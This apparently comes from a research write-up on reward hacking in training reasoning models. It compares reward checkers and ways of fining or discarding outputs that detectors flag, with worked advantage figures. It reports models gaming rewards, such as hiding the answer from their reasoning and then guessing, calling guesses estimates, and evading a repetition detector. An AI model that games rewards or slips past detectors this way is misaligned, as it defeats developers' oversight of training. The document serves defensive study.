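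The renamed-task checker appears to have worked well as a reward because it tests for what the researchers wanted, a rule that doesn't depend on particular names. But the near-zero gap comes from the same test that supplied the reward. A model could still list every eastbound train by its features, such as "a red car and two long ones, or a blue car and a short one", and that list would survive renaming.

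Rewards based on a surface sign can go badly wrong. One of the 50 rewards that Ahmadi and colleagues tested was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. It deducted a point if the correct answer appeared there and added one otherwise. The model learned to keep the correct answer out of its reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone. Similarly, a penalty for writing two normal forces might teach a policy to leave 19.6 N uncorrected.

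If the penalty exempts declared estimates, a model can avoid it by labelling every guess as an estimate. Letting the model decline to answer may give it a better alternative to guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* tested prompts that forbade shortcuts but allowed models to say that they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The strictest prompt cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. These models were following a prompt, so training with the same rule might have a different effect.

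A developer who uses one detector in the reward should keep a different detector out of the reward. Decoys are a good choice for the held-out detector because they take few resources to use and don't rely on a judge model.

### Fining or discarding flagged outputs

A developer who uses a detector in training can penalise the outputs it flags or discard them before the update. In the earlier group of eight, seven honest attempts tie and one list earns extra credit. If the detector misses the list, the list keeps its advantage of +2.65. A penalty large enough to put its reward below the others changes the advantage to −2.65. Discarding the list leaves seven tied outputs, so there is no update.

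The next table assumes that the detector catches 61% of lists, the share of hacks that the judges caught in the guess-and-check audit, and flags no honest attempts.

| Response to a flagged list | Advantage if caught | Advantage if missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | −2.65 | +2.65 | −0.58 |
| Discard | No update | +2.65 | +1.03 |

Discarding detected lists slows their spread but can't reverse it, because the lists the detector misses still earn a positive advantage. In this group, a penalty makes lists less common if the detector catches more than half of them.

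When the detector is wrong, penalizing flagged outputs does more damage than discarding them. If it wrongly flags 17% of honest outputs, it flags at least one output in 77% of groups that contain eight honest attempts. When those attempts would otherwise tie, a penalty makes the flagged ones less likely, and if they share a habit such as self-correction, the policy learns to drop it. Discarding the flagged attempts produces no update.

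Both approaches also reinforce lists the detector misses, which is how the policy got past Cheng and colleagues' repetition detector. A penalty probably speeds this up because it also pushes the policy away from the forms the detector catches.

A gentler option is to rescore flagged outputs and give credit only for committed values that the final answer uses. The 15-item list would then score at most 0.2, for its compression. A correct solution that the detector flagged for writing 19.6 N before 17.0 N would still receive 1.0. Finding the committed values and their links takes more computation than running a simple matcher, but the developer would need to do it only for flagged outputs.
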